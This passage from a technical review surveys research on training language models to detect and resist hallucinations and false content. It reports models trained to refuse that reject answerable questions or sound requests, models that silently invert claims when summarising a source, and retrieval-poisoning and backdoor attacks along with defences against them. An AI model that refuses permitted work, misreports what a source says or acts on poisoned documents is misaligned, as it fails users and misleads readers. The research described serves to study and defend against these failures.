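| Random forest (a non-linear classifier) | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The scores on SQuAD are all close to chance. Detectors trained on SQuAD did about as badly on RAGTruth, and so did most of those trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another. But the table overstates the drop, because the RAGTruth column includes the benefit of recognising the task. Within single tasks the linear probe scored only 0.64 to 0.69, so it was a weak detector even on RAGTruth. The labels also differ, since RAGTruth's annotators marked unsupported words, whereas for SQuAD a language model compared each answer with a reference answer.

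The researchers don't claim that such detectors are definitely impossible, and they write that new methods might succeed. They also accept that existing methods may transfer between particular pairs of datasets, or may work for a narrower target such as untruthful answers.

### Newer results for activations

Studies from 2026 fit that cautious reading. *PARALLAX* compared 22 methods and found that two supervised probes reached an AUC of 0.91 on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, but only about 0.47 on RAGTruth. (It puts all 22 methods between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, although its detailed results include one at 0.78 and another at 0.39.)

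High scores on some older benchmarks are weak evidence that a method can detect hallucinations. In the usual HaluEval set-up, the prompt contains both the correct and the hallucinated answer, and a simple comparison of their wording distinguishes them with an AUC of 0.98, without using the model's activations. When the model wrote its own answers instead, one probe's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

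*PARALLAX* also trained this probe on each of six datasets and tested it on the other five. Only two of the 30 transfers scored above 0.60, and the better one, from HaluEval to HaluBench, scored 0.725. When trained on RAGTruth, the probe scored 0.31 on HaluBench, so it usually rated true answers as more likely to be false than answers that were actually false. A score that far below 0.5 suggests that the probe relied on a cue that has the opposite meaning in the new data. As in the Samsung study, the probe often had little skill to transfer, since it scored below 0.60 on four of the six datasets even when it was trained and tested on the same dataset.

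Two studies look for a small group of neurons whose activity predicts hallucination, and their results conflict on how well those predictions transfer to new subject areas. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) covers six subject areas and reports an average AUC of 0.783 within an area but only 0.563 across areas. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports much better transfer for Gemma 3 4B. A probe trained on trivia questions scored 0.868 on biomedical questions and 0.721 on another set of general questions, even though separate searches on each dataset picked out partly different neurons. To explain the conflict, the studies would need to use the same models and questions. For now, good transfer from one dataset to another is weak evidence that a probe will transfer to a third.

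### Finding real errors in peer reviews

Detectors that read both the text and its source have done somewhat better. For example, Yang and colleagues' self-play detector improved on average on unfamiliar datasets. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested synthetic training more directly by looking for false claims in peer reviews of machine-learning papers, such as a complaint that a paper lacks a comparison it actually contains. They had a language model insert errors into human-written reviews and trained detectors to check each review against the paper.

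Existing detectors transferred poorly to this task. Four specialised ones classified 51% or 52% of reviews correctly, and GPT-5.2 with a prompt classified 58% correctly. After training on the synthetic errors, a model with 3 billion parameters reached 84% and one with 32 billion reached 90%. The trained detectors' F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average when other language models inserted the errors, and it also changed little when the reviews came from a different conference. However, both tests were similar to the training conditions, because the other models followed the same list of error types and both conferences cover machine learning.

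For a harder test using real errors, Lin and colleagues annotated 1,161 unmodified reviews and found 20 errors that reviewers had made. The largest detector, trained only on synthetic errors from the other conference, caught all 20. It also flagged 22.1% of the reviews without errors, or about 250, so only about 7% of its flags were correct. Some false alarms occurred where a reviewer had quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper under review.

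This is good evidence that synthetic training can help people find real errors, if someone checks the flags. But 20 errors is a small sample, and even with a perfect score, the detector's true recall could plausibly be as low as 83%. The errors were also in reviews written by people, so the test doesn't show that the detector would catch a language model's mistakes.

### A measured drop in restored images

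In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) measured transfer from synthetic to real errors in a different field, the restoration of low-quality brain scans. A hallucination there is a realistic-looking structure that the true image lacks. Some contradict the low-quality scan, much as a false sentence can contradict its source. Others are wrong but compatible with the scan, which lacks the detail to rule them out.

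For each of 1,450 brain images, the researchers produced one ordinary restoration and one with each kind of hallucination. They trained a detector on these restorations to judge a restoration from the restored image and the low-quality scan, without the true image. They hand-labelled 300 outputs from three other restoration models and tested the detector on them.

| Test images | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
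| Synthetic, contradicting the scan | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Synthetic, compatible with the scan | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Real outputs | 0.73 | 0.63 |

AUC is safer to compare than F1, which also depends on the share of images with hallucinations. The AUC on real outputs is far below 0.91 but only 0.04 below 0.77, and with 300 real images that smaller difference could be chance. If most real hallucinations are compatible with the scan, the detector may have lost very little of its ability. It also did better on the real outputs than seven standard measures of image quality, which scored between 0.42 and 0.58 even though they compare each output with the true image.

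Two features of the test could have lowered the score on real outputs. The real outputs came from different models than the synthetic ones, so the generator changed along with the kind of error. The labels may also be unreliable. In a separate check, two experts marked hallucinated regions in 50 images, and their agreement was only 0.30 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

This moderate drop is much smaller than the one in the Sudoku experiment on error-injection training, where performance collapsed on real errors. However, the image detector judges other models' outputs, while the Sudoku model had to notice an error in its own working.

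### The same question in other words

A model's skill may also depend on how a user phrases a question. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) tested ten models on questions paired with documents containing the answers. It kept the documents fixed and searched for rewordings that kept a question's meaning but made the model's answer unfaithful. The table shows the share of originally faithful answers that became unfaithful for the five commercial models in one of two series of tests.

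| Model | General facts | Financial documents | Passages that contradict common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 10% | 16% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14% | 16% | 47% |
| GPT-5-nano | 22% | 25% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 24% | 25% | 70% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 40% | 51% | 57% |

These are worst-case figures because the researchers searched for wordings that would cause failures. Ordinary rephrasing should cause far fewer failures. The last column is harder to interpret because its passages are deliberately false. An answer faithful to the passage has to repeat the falsehood, so some answers counted as failures may be factually correct.

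Many of the failures in this series were not hallucinations in the ordinary sense. 29% involved faulty reasoning, and 23% involved abstaining or hedging although the document contained the answer. Only 11% contained unsupported or invented material. The judge was a language model, and human annotators agreed with it less on whether a rewording kept the meaning than on whether an answer was unfaithful, so some rewordings may have changed the question slightly.

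Even so, the results for general facts are a warning against training on one fixed wording per question. All five models had answered each of those questions faithfully in its original wording, so a test using only that wording would have found no weakness. Training examples should include several equivalent wordings with the same correct response, and tests should include wordings that training never used. Sharma and colleagues didn't test whether such training would help. They also used mostly small models that don't reason at length before answering, so the failure rates of the strongest current models could be quite different.

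### A test protocol

1. Define the target narrowly enough that two people would usually agree on a label, such as "a claim in a news summary that the article does not support".
2. Set aside a familiar test set from the same source as the training data, and choose the threshold for flagging without looking at any other test set.
3. Build one test set for each of the five changes, keeping everything else as close to the training data as possible. Then add a set that changes all five together, since real use often will.
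4. Collect the real errors from the model that the detector will check. Annotators should also read statements that the detector didn't flag, or nobody can measure how many errors it missed.
5. Keep all rewordings of a question on the same side of the split, and score the worst wording as well as the average one.

Every test set needs the same baselines:

| Baseline | What it guards against |
|---|---|
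| Flag everything | An F1 that comes from a high share of false statements |
| A classifier that sees the style and length of a claim but not the source | Cues in the wording |
| A rule that uses only the task or the model that wrote the text | Uneven error rates, as in RAGTruth |
| The untrained model, with the same prompt and source text | Credit for a skill the model already had |

A separate check should test whether the model is judging statements by their length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucinated answers tend to be longer, and that length alone often detects them as well as more elaborate methods do. The link between length and hallucination may be partly real, because a longer answer has more room for mistakes. The true and false statements in the test should be of similar length, as in the training data.

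The results should give recall, the false-alarm rate and AUC for each test set separately, along with the precision to expect at the share of false statements in real use. They should also show how much of the improvement from training survives, as in this invented example:

| AUC | Familiar fakes | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Trained detector | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Gain from training | 0.25 | 0.02 |

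The trained model scores an AUC of 0.70 on real errors, but the untrained model does almost as well, so hardly any of the trained skill has transferred.

Each figure also needs a margin of error, which depends mainly on the number of real errors in the test. To measure a recall of about 70% to within 5 percentage points, researchers need roughly 320 real errors. If 5% of a model's claims are false, annotators would have to check about 6,400 claims to find that many.

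## Side effects: false alarms, silent rewriting and learned falsehoods

Training that helps a model catch more false statements can make it worse in ordinary use. The model may start to reject true statements, change a source's claims without telling the reader, or learn some of the false statements in its training data as facts. An evaluation that counts only the falsehoods a model catches won't reveal any of these problems.

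### Why training on falsehoods teaches suspicion

If 90% of the statements in a training set are false, the model minimises its loss on statements it can't classify by giving "false" a probability of 90%. It will then flag nearly all such statements, though most of them are true in ordinary use. The model can also learn to treat a harmless feature as a sign of falsehood. The fine-tuned model that rejected every sound question about cancer apparently learned to treat the topic this way.

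Adding true text to the training data helps only if it has the same form as the false text. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, mixed 1,611 false claims, each with a correction, into 30,609 ordinary question-and-answer pairs. About 95% of the examples were truthful, but none showed the models a true claim that they should accept. After this training, four open models rejected an average of 76.0% of 200 new false claims, up from 45.8%. Raza and colleagues didn't measure how many true claims the models rejected, so the models may have become better at recognizing false claims, more likely to reject any claim, or both. They warn that a model trained heavily on health misinformation might refuse to discuss vaccines at all.

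Even one unanswerable example in a prompt can make models more reluctant to answer. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026), adding one led 13 models to decline 272 answerable questions that they had previously answered. Their earlier answers to those questions had been nearly as good as their answers to the rest, with an average F1 of 0.70 compared with 0.75, so the added caution did little to filter out poor answers.

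### Training with genuine counterparts

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of the trade-off. They fine-tuned two small open models that could submit forms, send payments, share messages and schedule events. The training set had 249 false notices, which the model should decline to act on, and 249 genuine ones, which it should act on. They trained control models on genuine notices only. They tested the models on 204 real attacks, such as scam text messages, and 203 genuine requests. In half of the tests, the model first had to rate how trustworthy the notice was.

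| Model and test | Harmful actions, control | Harmful actions, trained on both kinds | Genuine requests done correctly, control | Genuine requests done correctly, trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating first | 97.2% | 27.3% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | 97.9% | 70.9% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, rating first | 98.7% | 15.5% | 99.3% | 83.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 98.7% | 43.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

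The control models acted more often than the untrained ones, so the table somewhat overstates the protection. For example, Llama with the rating question carried out 77.5% of harmful actions before training.

Although the rating question never appeared in the training data, it greatly increased how often both trained models declined attacks and genuine requests. The number of false alarms therefore depends on the prompt as well as the training, so a test with one prompt may badly underestimate it.

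Suppose 10 of every 1,000 notices are false. With the rating question, Gemma's training would prevent about 8 harmful actions and lose about 152 genuine ones. Without the question, it would prevent about 5 and lose about 5. A fraudulent payment may do far more harm than an unnecessary refusal, so losing 152 genuine actions to prevent 8 harmful ones could still be worthwhile for some tools, but probably not for a calendar.

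The genuine notices may not have been similar enough to the false ones. In the published example, the false notice says that a university has closed and that students must reapply for financial aid by 5 PM that day, while the genuine one says that registration for a volunteer fair is open. A model could tell these apart by urgency alone, and would then refuse a genuine notice about a deadline. Kanaan and colleagues also didn't train a model on false notices alone, so we can't tell from their experiment how many false alarms the genuine ones prevented.

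A lower trust rating for false items doesn't by itself show better judgment. In separate prompting experiments, Kanaan and colleagues therefore reported AUC together with the response criterion, which measures how readily a model distrusts items of either kind. Putting an unrelated message in the prompt shifted Llama's criterion by 0.28 towards distrust but left its AUC at 0.67. The model trusted less and discriminated no better. (The "misinformation" in that test was machine-written text that turned out to be mostly true or unverifiable, so this AUC measures how well the model separated it from official guidance.)

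### Rewards that make refusing too easy

In reinforcement learning, the reward for refusing strongly affects the number of false alarms. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on roughly 70% answerable questions and 30% unanswerable ones, which had missing information, false premises or contradictions. The model earned 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and up to 1 for declining an unanswerable question, depending on whether it correctly explained the problem.

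If the model can't tell the two kinds apart, abstaining earns at most 0.3 points on average. Answering earns 0.7*p*, where *p* is the chance of being right on an answerable question. Without a penalty for wrong refusals, abstaining can therefore earn more whenever *p* is below about 0.43. A penalty of 1 point reduces the average for abstaining to at most 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so answering is always better. A penalty of 0.5 is just enough to have the same effect, at −0.05. The results fit this calculation well:

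| Training | Answerable questions refused | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 48.8% | 9.4% |
| No penalty for wrong refusals | 36.2% | 46.1% | 82.4% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 22.8% | 57.1% | 63.9% |
| Penalty of 1 | 20.4% | 57.2% | 68.1% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 0.5% | 67.5% | 4.4% |

Liang and colleagues compare their final model with the untrained one and describe the increase in false refusals, from 18.8% to 20.4%, as modest. The drawback seems larger in comparison with the last row, where similar training without unanswerable questions nearly eliminated false refusals and gave 10 points more accuracy. Learning to refuse may therefore have prevented much of the improvement that ordinary training would have brought.

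Penalising wrong answers while giving abstentions zero can have a more extreme effect. Under this scoring, a rational model would still answer whenever it was confident enough. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, proved that training can instead push a model towards refusing everything. Let *a* be the probability that the model answers a question, and *v* the internal score that determines it. In the simplest case, training changes *v* at the rate

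$$a(1-a)\,\big[m-\beta(v-v_0)\big]$$

where *m* is the expected score for answering. The term with β is the usual anchor, which pulls *v* back towards its starting value *v*<sub>0</sub>. If every question had its own *v*, the model would settle close to the right decision for each. But questions share the model's weights, so the poor scores on hard questions also drag down *v* on easy ones. As *a* approaches zero, so does the factor *a*(1 − *a*), which weakens the reward and the anchor together. At *a* = 0.5 the factor is 0.25, and at *a* = 0.00002 it is 12,500 times smaller. The model then has almost nothing pulling it back.

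Che and colleagues observed a 1.5-billion-parameter model stop answering questions that it could answer. On 500 such questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. They had deliberately chosen a mixture on which answering everything loses points, so the result shows that this collapse can happen, but not how often it does. A single run with a larger model also collapsed, then recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

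The reward curve doesn't reveal excessive refusal, because refusing everything raises the average score from below zero to zero. Forcing the model to answer the questions it refuses is a much better check, since it shows which refusals are false alarms and which reflect real ignorance. To address the problem, Che and colleagues make the model answer every question and report its confidence during training, then apply a confidence threshold only when people use it.

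Wrong labels can also teach a model to refuse almost everything. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, trained a model to decide whether evidence supports a causal claim. The training penalized false refusals, and the model's refusal rate on 281 sound claims fell from 8.9% to 1.1%. A version trained with the answers shuffled among the claims refused 91.1%. An automatic judge produced these figures, and only five of the sound claims came from outside the training distribution, so the 1.1% is weak evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar claims.

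A low false-alarm rate on one task doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. The on-device model in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* almost never refused an answerable question, but it refused to summarise 18.4% of harmless texts. Each task needs its own set of true statements or sound requests, and the model needs to be tested on that set before and after training.

### Changing a source without telling the reader

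A model that has learned to correct falsehoods may also correct them when it should only report them. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a report that concludes that antibiotics cure the common cold.

| Response | Summary |
|---|---|
| Faithful | "The report concludes that antibiotics cure the common cold." |
| Faithful, with a separate disclaimer | "The report concludes that antibiotics cure the common cold. Note: this is false, because viruses cause colds." |
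| Hedged | "The report alleges that antibiotics may help with colds." |
| Silent inversion | "The report concludes that antibiotics do not cure the common cold." |

A silent inversion reverses the source's claim without any sign of the change. The last summary contains a true medical statement, so an ordinary test of factual accuracy could count it as a success, but it would mislead a reader who wants to know whether the report is reliable. The separate disclaimer gives the same medical information and still describes the report correctly.

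Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, measured how often models make such changes. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two documents in a pair are identical except for the claim, which agrees with what models believe in one version and conflicts with it in the other. Models then summarised both. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. The FaithGap is

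$$\text{FaithGap} = F_{\text{accepted}} - F_{\text{rejected}}$$

where *F* is the percentage of faithful summaries for claims that the model accepts or rejects. A model that reports 99% of accepted claims faithfully and 67% of rejected ones has a FaithGap of 32 points. Because the documents match, poor summarising in general can't explain the difference.

All the post-trained models had a positive gap with a plain request for a summary. It ranged from 3.8 points, for a small model without safety tuning, to 32.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap grew most during preference training with DPO:

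| Model | FaithGap after supervised fine-tuning | FaithGap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |

The kind of failure also changed. On safety topics, which include health misinformation and social bias, silent inversions by Tulu-3 70B rose from 6.2% to 46.9% of its summaries of rejected claims. Hedging, which hints at a change, rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. Claude Sonnet failed more visibly on these topics, refusing 46.6% of the time and silently inverting the claim 1.3% of the time. Two models with similar gaps can therefore pose very different risks to a reader.

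These models had general post-training, and the experiment did not isolate training against hallucination, so the link to such training is an inference, though a reasonable one. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that in many preference pairs, the rejected answer is a faithful summary of an objectionable claim. Anti-hallucination pairs could have the same effect if they always reject text containing a falsehood, even when the task is to report it. When they rebuilt the pairs so that faithful summaries were the preferred answers, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. This supports their explanation but leaves about half of the gap unexplained.

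It is unclear how strongly the result applies to plain factual errors. When 19 open models answered questions about the documents instead of summarising them, the average gap was 30.6 points on safety topics but only 9.5 on factual and mathematical ones. Safety data can't be the whole cause, though, because removing it from one model's training reduced the overall gap only from 21.8 to 20.2 points.

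The style of the document matters too. Across 4,592 responses to real social media posts containing health misinformation, seven models produced only two silent inversions and mostly weakened the claims instead. The 46.9% figure comes from formal documents that assert a false claim with great confidence, and is probably far too high for informal text.

Instructing models to be faithful reduced unfaithfulness in most of them but increased it in five of fifteen. Without the instruction, Gemma-3 12B often reported a claim and added a separate disclaimer. The instruction also prohibited these disclaimers, and the model's faithfulness on socially sensitive topics fell by 26.3 points. Training should therefore include tasks that require the model to report a falsehood accurately but allow disclaimers. Running the paired-document test before and after anti-hallucination training would show whether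 that training widens the gap.

### When false training text becomes a belief

Language models learn facts by predicting text, so they can learn falsehoods the same way. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, continued training eight models on text with added statements that gave some countries the wrong capital, such as Berlin for France. Each model had a control trained on the same material in the same order, except that the added statements named the right capital.

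The control separates the effect of false training data from the effect of further training in general. After training on false capitals, one model lost 4.39 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The version trained on true capitals lost only 0.31 points less, a difference that could easily be chance, so the drop is not good evidence of damage from misinformation.

Tian and Rizoiu then tested whether the models used the false capitals in decisions. In their game, a fixed program tries to identify a country's capital from eight cities. It asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is one of four cities, and picks the city that best fits the answers. After 1,000 false statements per country, the models chose the false capital over the true one in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons. In the game, they led the program to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage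 points more often than their truthful controls.

The game accounts for part of this gap, because the program can correct one wrong answer, but the gap is already present before that correction. On single questions that distinguished the false capital from the true one, the smallest model favoured the answer that fit the false capital 42.4% of the time, compared with about 28% for truthful controls. It had learned to repeat the false statement but did not consistently reason from it.

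A correct answer to a direct question can also hide damage. After 500 false statements per country, that model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the model switched from the true capital to the false one.

Later correction may not repair the model's decisions. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on false statements about capitals in place of true ones, then on the right capitals. The model then preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but found it in only 10.8% of games, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random picks. Truthful controls given the same extra training reached 88.4%. When the false statements had appeared beside true ones instead of replacing them, the corrected model found the true capital in 82.7% of games. Both results come from one model and three runs,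 so they show that a model can prefer the right answer and still make wrong decisions, but not how often this happens.

Training on real misinformation had a similar effect. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. After this training, 15 of the model's 36 answers asserted that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183, so searching for that number would have missed the other eight.

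### Which formats teach the falsehood

Tian and Rizoiu trained the model to predict false text that was not marked as false. Most training against hallucination avoids this, but some formats come close to it. The risk depends mainly on whether the loss rewards the model for writing the false words.

| Training format | Does the loss reward writing the falsehood? |
|---|---|
| Plain text containing false statements | Yes |
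| A conversation in which the loss covers every token, including the user's false claim | Yes |
| A false claim in the prompt, with a loss on the reply only | No, unless the reply repeats the claim |
| An inserted error that the loss skips, followed by a repair | No |
| A preference pair with the falsehood as the rejected answer | No, the loss favours the true answer over it |
| Self-play that rewards a generator for convincing falsehoods | Yes, for the generator |

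Kanaan and colleagues used the third format, with a fixed sentence as the reply to every false notice. The sentence doesn't repeat the false claim, so the model is less likely to absorb it. It is less clear whether a reply such as "It is false that Berlin is the capital of France" avoids absorption, because the loss covers the false words as well as the denial. The generator in self-play should be a separate model that nobody uses as an assistant.

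A warning label makes models absorb less of a falsehood but doesn't reliably stop them from absorbing it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on documents that opened with a notice saying they were synthetic and meant to instill a false belief. The models still came to believe the contents more than before, though less than without the notice. Models trained instead to pretend that the documents were true did not absorb the belief. These documents assert the falsehood at length after a single warning, whereas Raza and colleagues pair each false claim with a correction. Their format is probably safer, but they tested their models on new claims, so it is unclear whether the models absorbed any of the 1,611 false claims in the training set.

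A model's activations may not show whether it has stopped treating a statement as false. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained a model to accept facts placed between special tags in its prompt. An internal signal of falsity fell from 0.534 to 0.013 for false facts, about the same as for true ones. The model may have stopped treating the facts as false, or training may have changed its internal representation so that the tool measuring the signal could no longer detect it. Refitting the tool to the trained model didn't restore the difference between false and true facts, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

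Checking behaviour is safer. Researchers can ask about the training falsehoods directly, in new wordings, and through tasks that depend on the facts, then compare the answers with those of a model trained on true versions of the same statements. They should search for the false story as well as its exact names and numbers.

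## How adversarial training compares with other defences

Adversarial training is expensive before release because researchers pay for false statements, labels and training runs. It adds little cost afterwards because the trained model answers at its usual speed. It comes with no guarantee, and it works best on errors that resemble its training examples. Other defences limit the damage that a few false documents can do, teach the model to abstain, or check its answers as it gives them.

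Most studies of these defences compare methods of the same kind. Comparisons between different kinds therefore rely on results from different models and test sets, which makes any overall ranking doubtful.

### Different training on the same errors

In *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) kept the false statements fixed and varied only how models learned from them. Using FAVA's passages with inserted errors, they trained some copies of Qwen3-8B by supervised fine-tuning and others by DPO. They trained another copy only to label each token as sound or corrupted, then removed the part that output the labels, kept the other changes to the model's weights, and had the model write as usual.

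The models summarised documents from 11 datasets not used in training, and a fact-checking model scored each summary sentence from 0 to 1 on how well the source supported it.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling each token | 0.871 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.853 |
| DPO | 0.847 |
| Labelling whole summaries | 0.843 |

The differences are small and the grader makes mistakes, but it is surprising that a model trained only to detect errors wrote more faithfully than models trained to write.

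Huang and colleagues also tested whether the false examples were necessary. Training on sound tokens alone did significantly worse than training on a similar number of tokens that included both sound and false ones, which is fairly direct evidence that the false examples helped. In another control, Qwen improved on its original score even with random labels, so some of its gain must have come from something other than learning which tokens were false. Random labels substantially harmed the Llama and Gemma models, as one would expect.

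### Outvoting a few false documents

A provable defence guarantees a result no matter what an attacker writes, as long as the attacker controls only a limited number of documents. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced one called RobustRAG. It divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers. A false passage can then affect only the answer from its own group.

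Suppose a search returns ten documents about the Tarn Bridge, and the model uses each one separately to answer when the bridge opened. Seven answers give 1931 and three give 1913. An attacker who replaces one document can, at worst, change one vote from 1931 to 1913.

| Documents replaced | Votes for 1931 | Votes for 1913 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 | 1931 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 1931 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | Tie |

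If the leading answer has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, the leader stays ahead after *k* replacements when *a* − *k* > *b* + *k*, or *k* < (*a* − *b*)/2. Here *k* must be less than 2, so the result survives one corrupted document but not two.

Adversarial training can't offer this protection, because a sufficiently persuasive document could still fool the trained model. But the guarantee only means that the winning answer won't change, so if seven of the ten pages repeat the same misconception, the vote will reliably return it. A false premise in the user's question can also distort all ten answers, because the question is part of every prompt.

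Voting also requires answers that a program can count. Free-text answers may state the same fact in different words, so RobustRAG needs a more flexible way to combine them, such as comparing keywords. Questions that require facts from several documents are harder still. Putting more documents in each group makes these questions answerable, but each false passage can then corrupt the answer from a larger share of the documents.

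### PRA-RAG

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, aim for similar protection with a single answer from the model. With the default settings, their system works as follows:

1. It retrieves eight documents and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It forms all 56 possible groups of three documents and joins the embeddings within each group.
3. It picks the most central group, meaning the one that needs the smallest radius to take in more than half of the 56.
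4. It averages the embeddings of that group's three documents, giving more weight to those most similar to the question, and the language model answers from the average.

The method depends on most groups being free of poisoned documents. One poisoned document leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean (62.5%), but two leave only 20 (36%). The default system therefore tolerates one poisoned document, like the vote in the Tarn Bridge example. The main tests stayed within this limit because they poisoned 20% of the eight documents, rounded down to one.

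The guarantee is much weaker than the vote's. It limits the angle by which poisoning can move the chosen embedding, but a small angle doesn't ensure a correct answer. The published limits under attack are also very wide, ranging from 69° to 89° for Mistral-7B and from 99° to 134° for Vicuna-7B. At 90°, two embeddings have no similarity by the measure Tan and colleagues use, so the guarantee for Vicuna doesn't ensure that the poisoned embedding has any similarity to the original.

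To show that the chosen group is clean, the proof also assumes that every group with a poisoned document lies clearly apart from most of the clean groups. Tan and colleagues write elsewhere that they don't need such strict separation, but this is hard to reconcile with the proof. A copy of a true page with 1931 changed to 1913 would probably have almost the same embedding as the original, so the assumption is least plausible for subtle falsehoods.

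In practice, PRA-RAG works better than its guarantee suggests. Tan and colleagues compared it with other defences on the same questions, from a set called Natural Questions:

| Model and defence | Correct, no attack | Correct, under attack | Gave the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral-7B** | | | |
| No defence | 61% | 26% | 46% |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 66% | 9% |
| RAGForensics | 41% | 41% | 7% |
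| PRA-RAG | 60% | 62% | 1% |
| **Vicuna-7B** | | | |
| No defence | 67% | 31% | 45% |
| RobustRAG | 48% | 40% | 8% |
| RAGForensics | 60% | 58% | 3% |
| PRA-RAG | 53% | 49% | 1% |

When there is no attack, PRA-RAG lowers accuracy by one point with Mistral and 14 points with Vicuna. On HotpotQA, the size of the drop with Mistral is unclear, because Tan and colleagues report its accuracy without an attack as 38% in one table and 49% in another, compared with 55% for the undefended system.

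A defence can also block the attacker's answer without producing the right one. Under attack, Vicuna with PRA-RAG gave the attacker's answer 1% of the time and the right answer only 49% of the time. In the remaining half of cases, it made other mistakes or failed to answer.

PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question on this set, compared with 27 for RobustRAG. In a larger test with 20 documents, four of them poisoned, slightly fewer than half of the groups of three were clean. The guarantee therefore no longer applied, but attacks still succeeded at most 3% of the time.

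The comparison doesn't include an adversarially trained model. Fang and colleagues' training made a model much more resistant to counterfactual passages without adding computation per question, but they used different attacks from those in the comparison and always supplied the correct passage alongside them. Adversarial training of the retriever, as in RAGuard, had no clear effect in small tests.

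### Perturbing the model's internal activations

Adversarial training for images relies on a bound within which the correct label can't change, and sentences have no such bound. Latent adversarial training gets the bound back by changing the model's internal activations and leaving the text alone. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the objective for a version that trains models to resist harmful requests:

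$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2<6}\;\Big[L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)-L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)\Big]$$

Here *f* is the part of the model that turns the prompt *x* into activations, and *g* is the rest, which turns activations into text. The harmless response is *y* and the harmful one is *ỹ*. In the inner step, an adversary makes 16 small updates to find the change δ that makes the harmless response least likely relative to the harmful one. In the outer step, training adjusts the weights to counteract the effect of δ.

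Suppose the unperturbed model has a loss of 0.2 on the harmless response and 3.0 on the harmful one. Subtracting the second from the first gives a difference of −2.8. The adversary might find a perturbation that raises the first loss to 1.5 and lowers the second to 0.6. The difference is then 0.9, so the model is now more likely to give the harmful response than the harmless one. Training lowers the difference again while the perturbation is still applied.

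Because the method perturbs the model's activations and leaves the prompt unchanged, the right response stays the same and nobody has to check a new label. If the method worked for false statements, it would remove one of the main burdens of adversarial training. But the perturbed activations may not correspond to any text that a user could write, so a model that resists them may still accept false sentences.

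A related method, continuous adversarial training, perturbs the embeddings of the input tokens. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses it mathematically in a simplified model.

The evidence for these methods mostly concerns harmful behaviour. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) reports better resistance to unseen jailbreaks and backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour. It also mentions an earlier experiment in which ordinary adversarial training strengthened a backdoor, so training on adversarial text can leave a hidden problem in place or make it worse. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) perturbs a model's activations to make it agree with undesirable statements about personality, and trains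 it to resist.

*Improving Factuality in Large Language Models via Decoding-Time Hallucinatory and Truthful Comparators* (2024) comes closest to applying the idea to false content. It uses a hallucinated response to calculate a change to the word embeddings, then trains the model to give the factual response despite that change. However, this is only one step in training one of the system's two comparator models, so good results for the whole system wouldn't show that this step helped.

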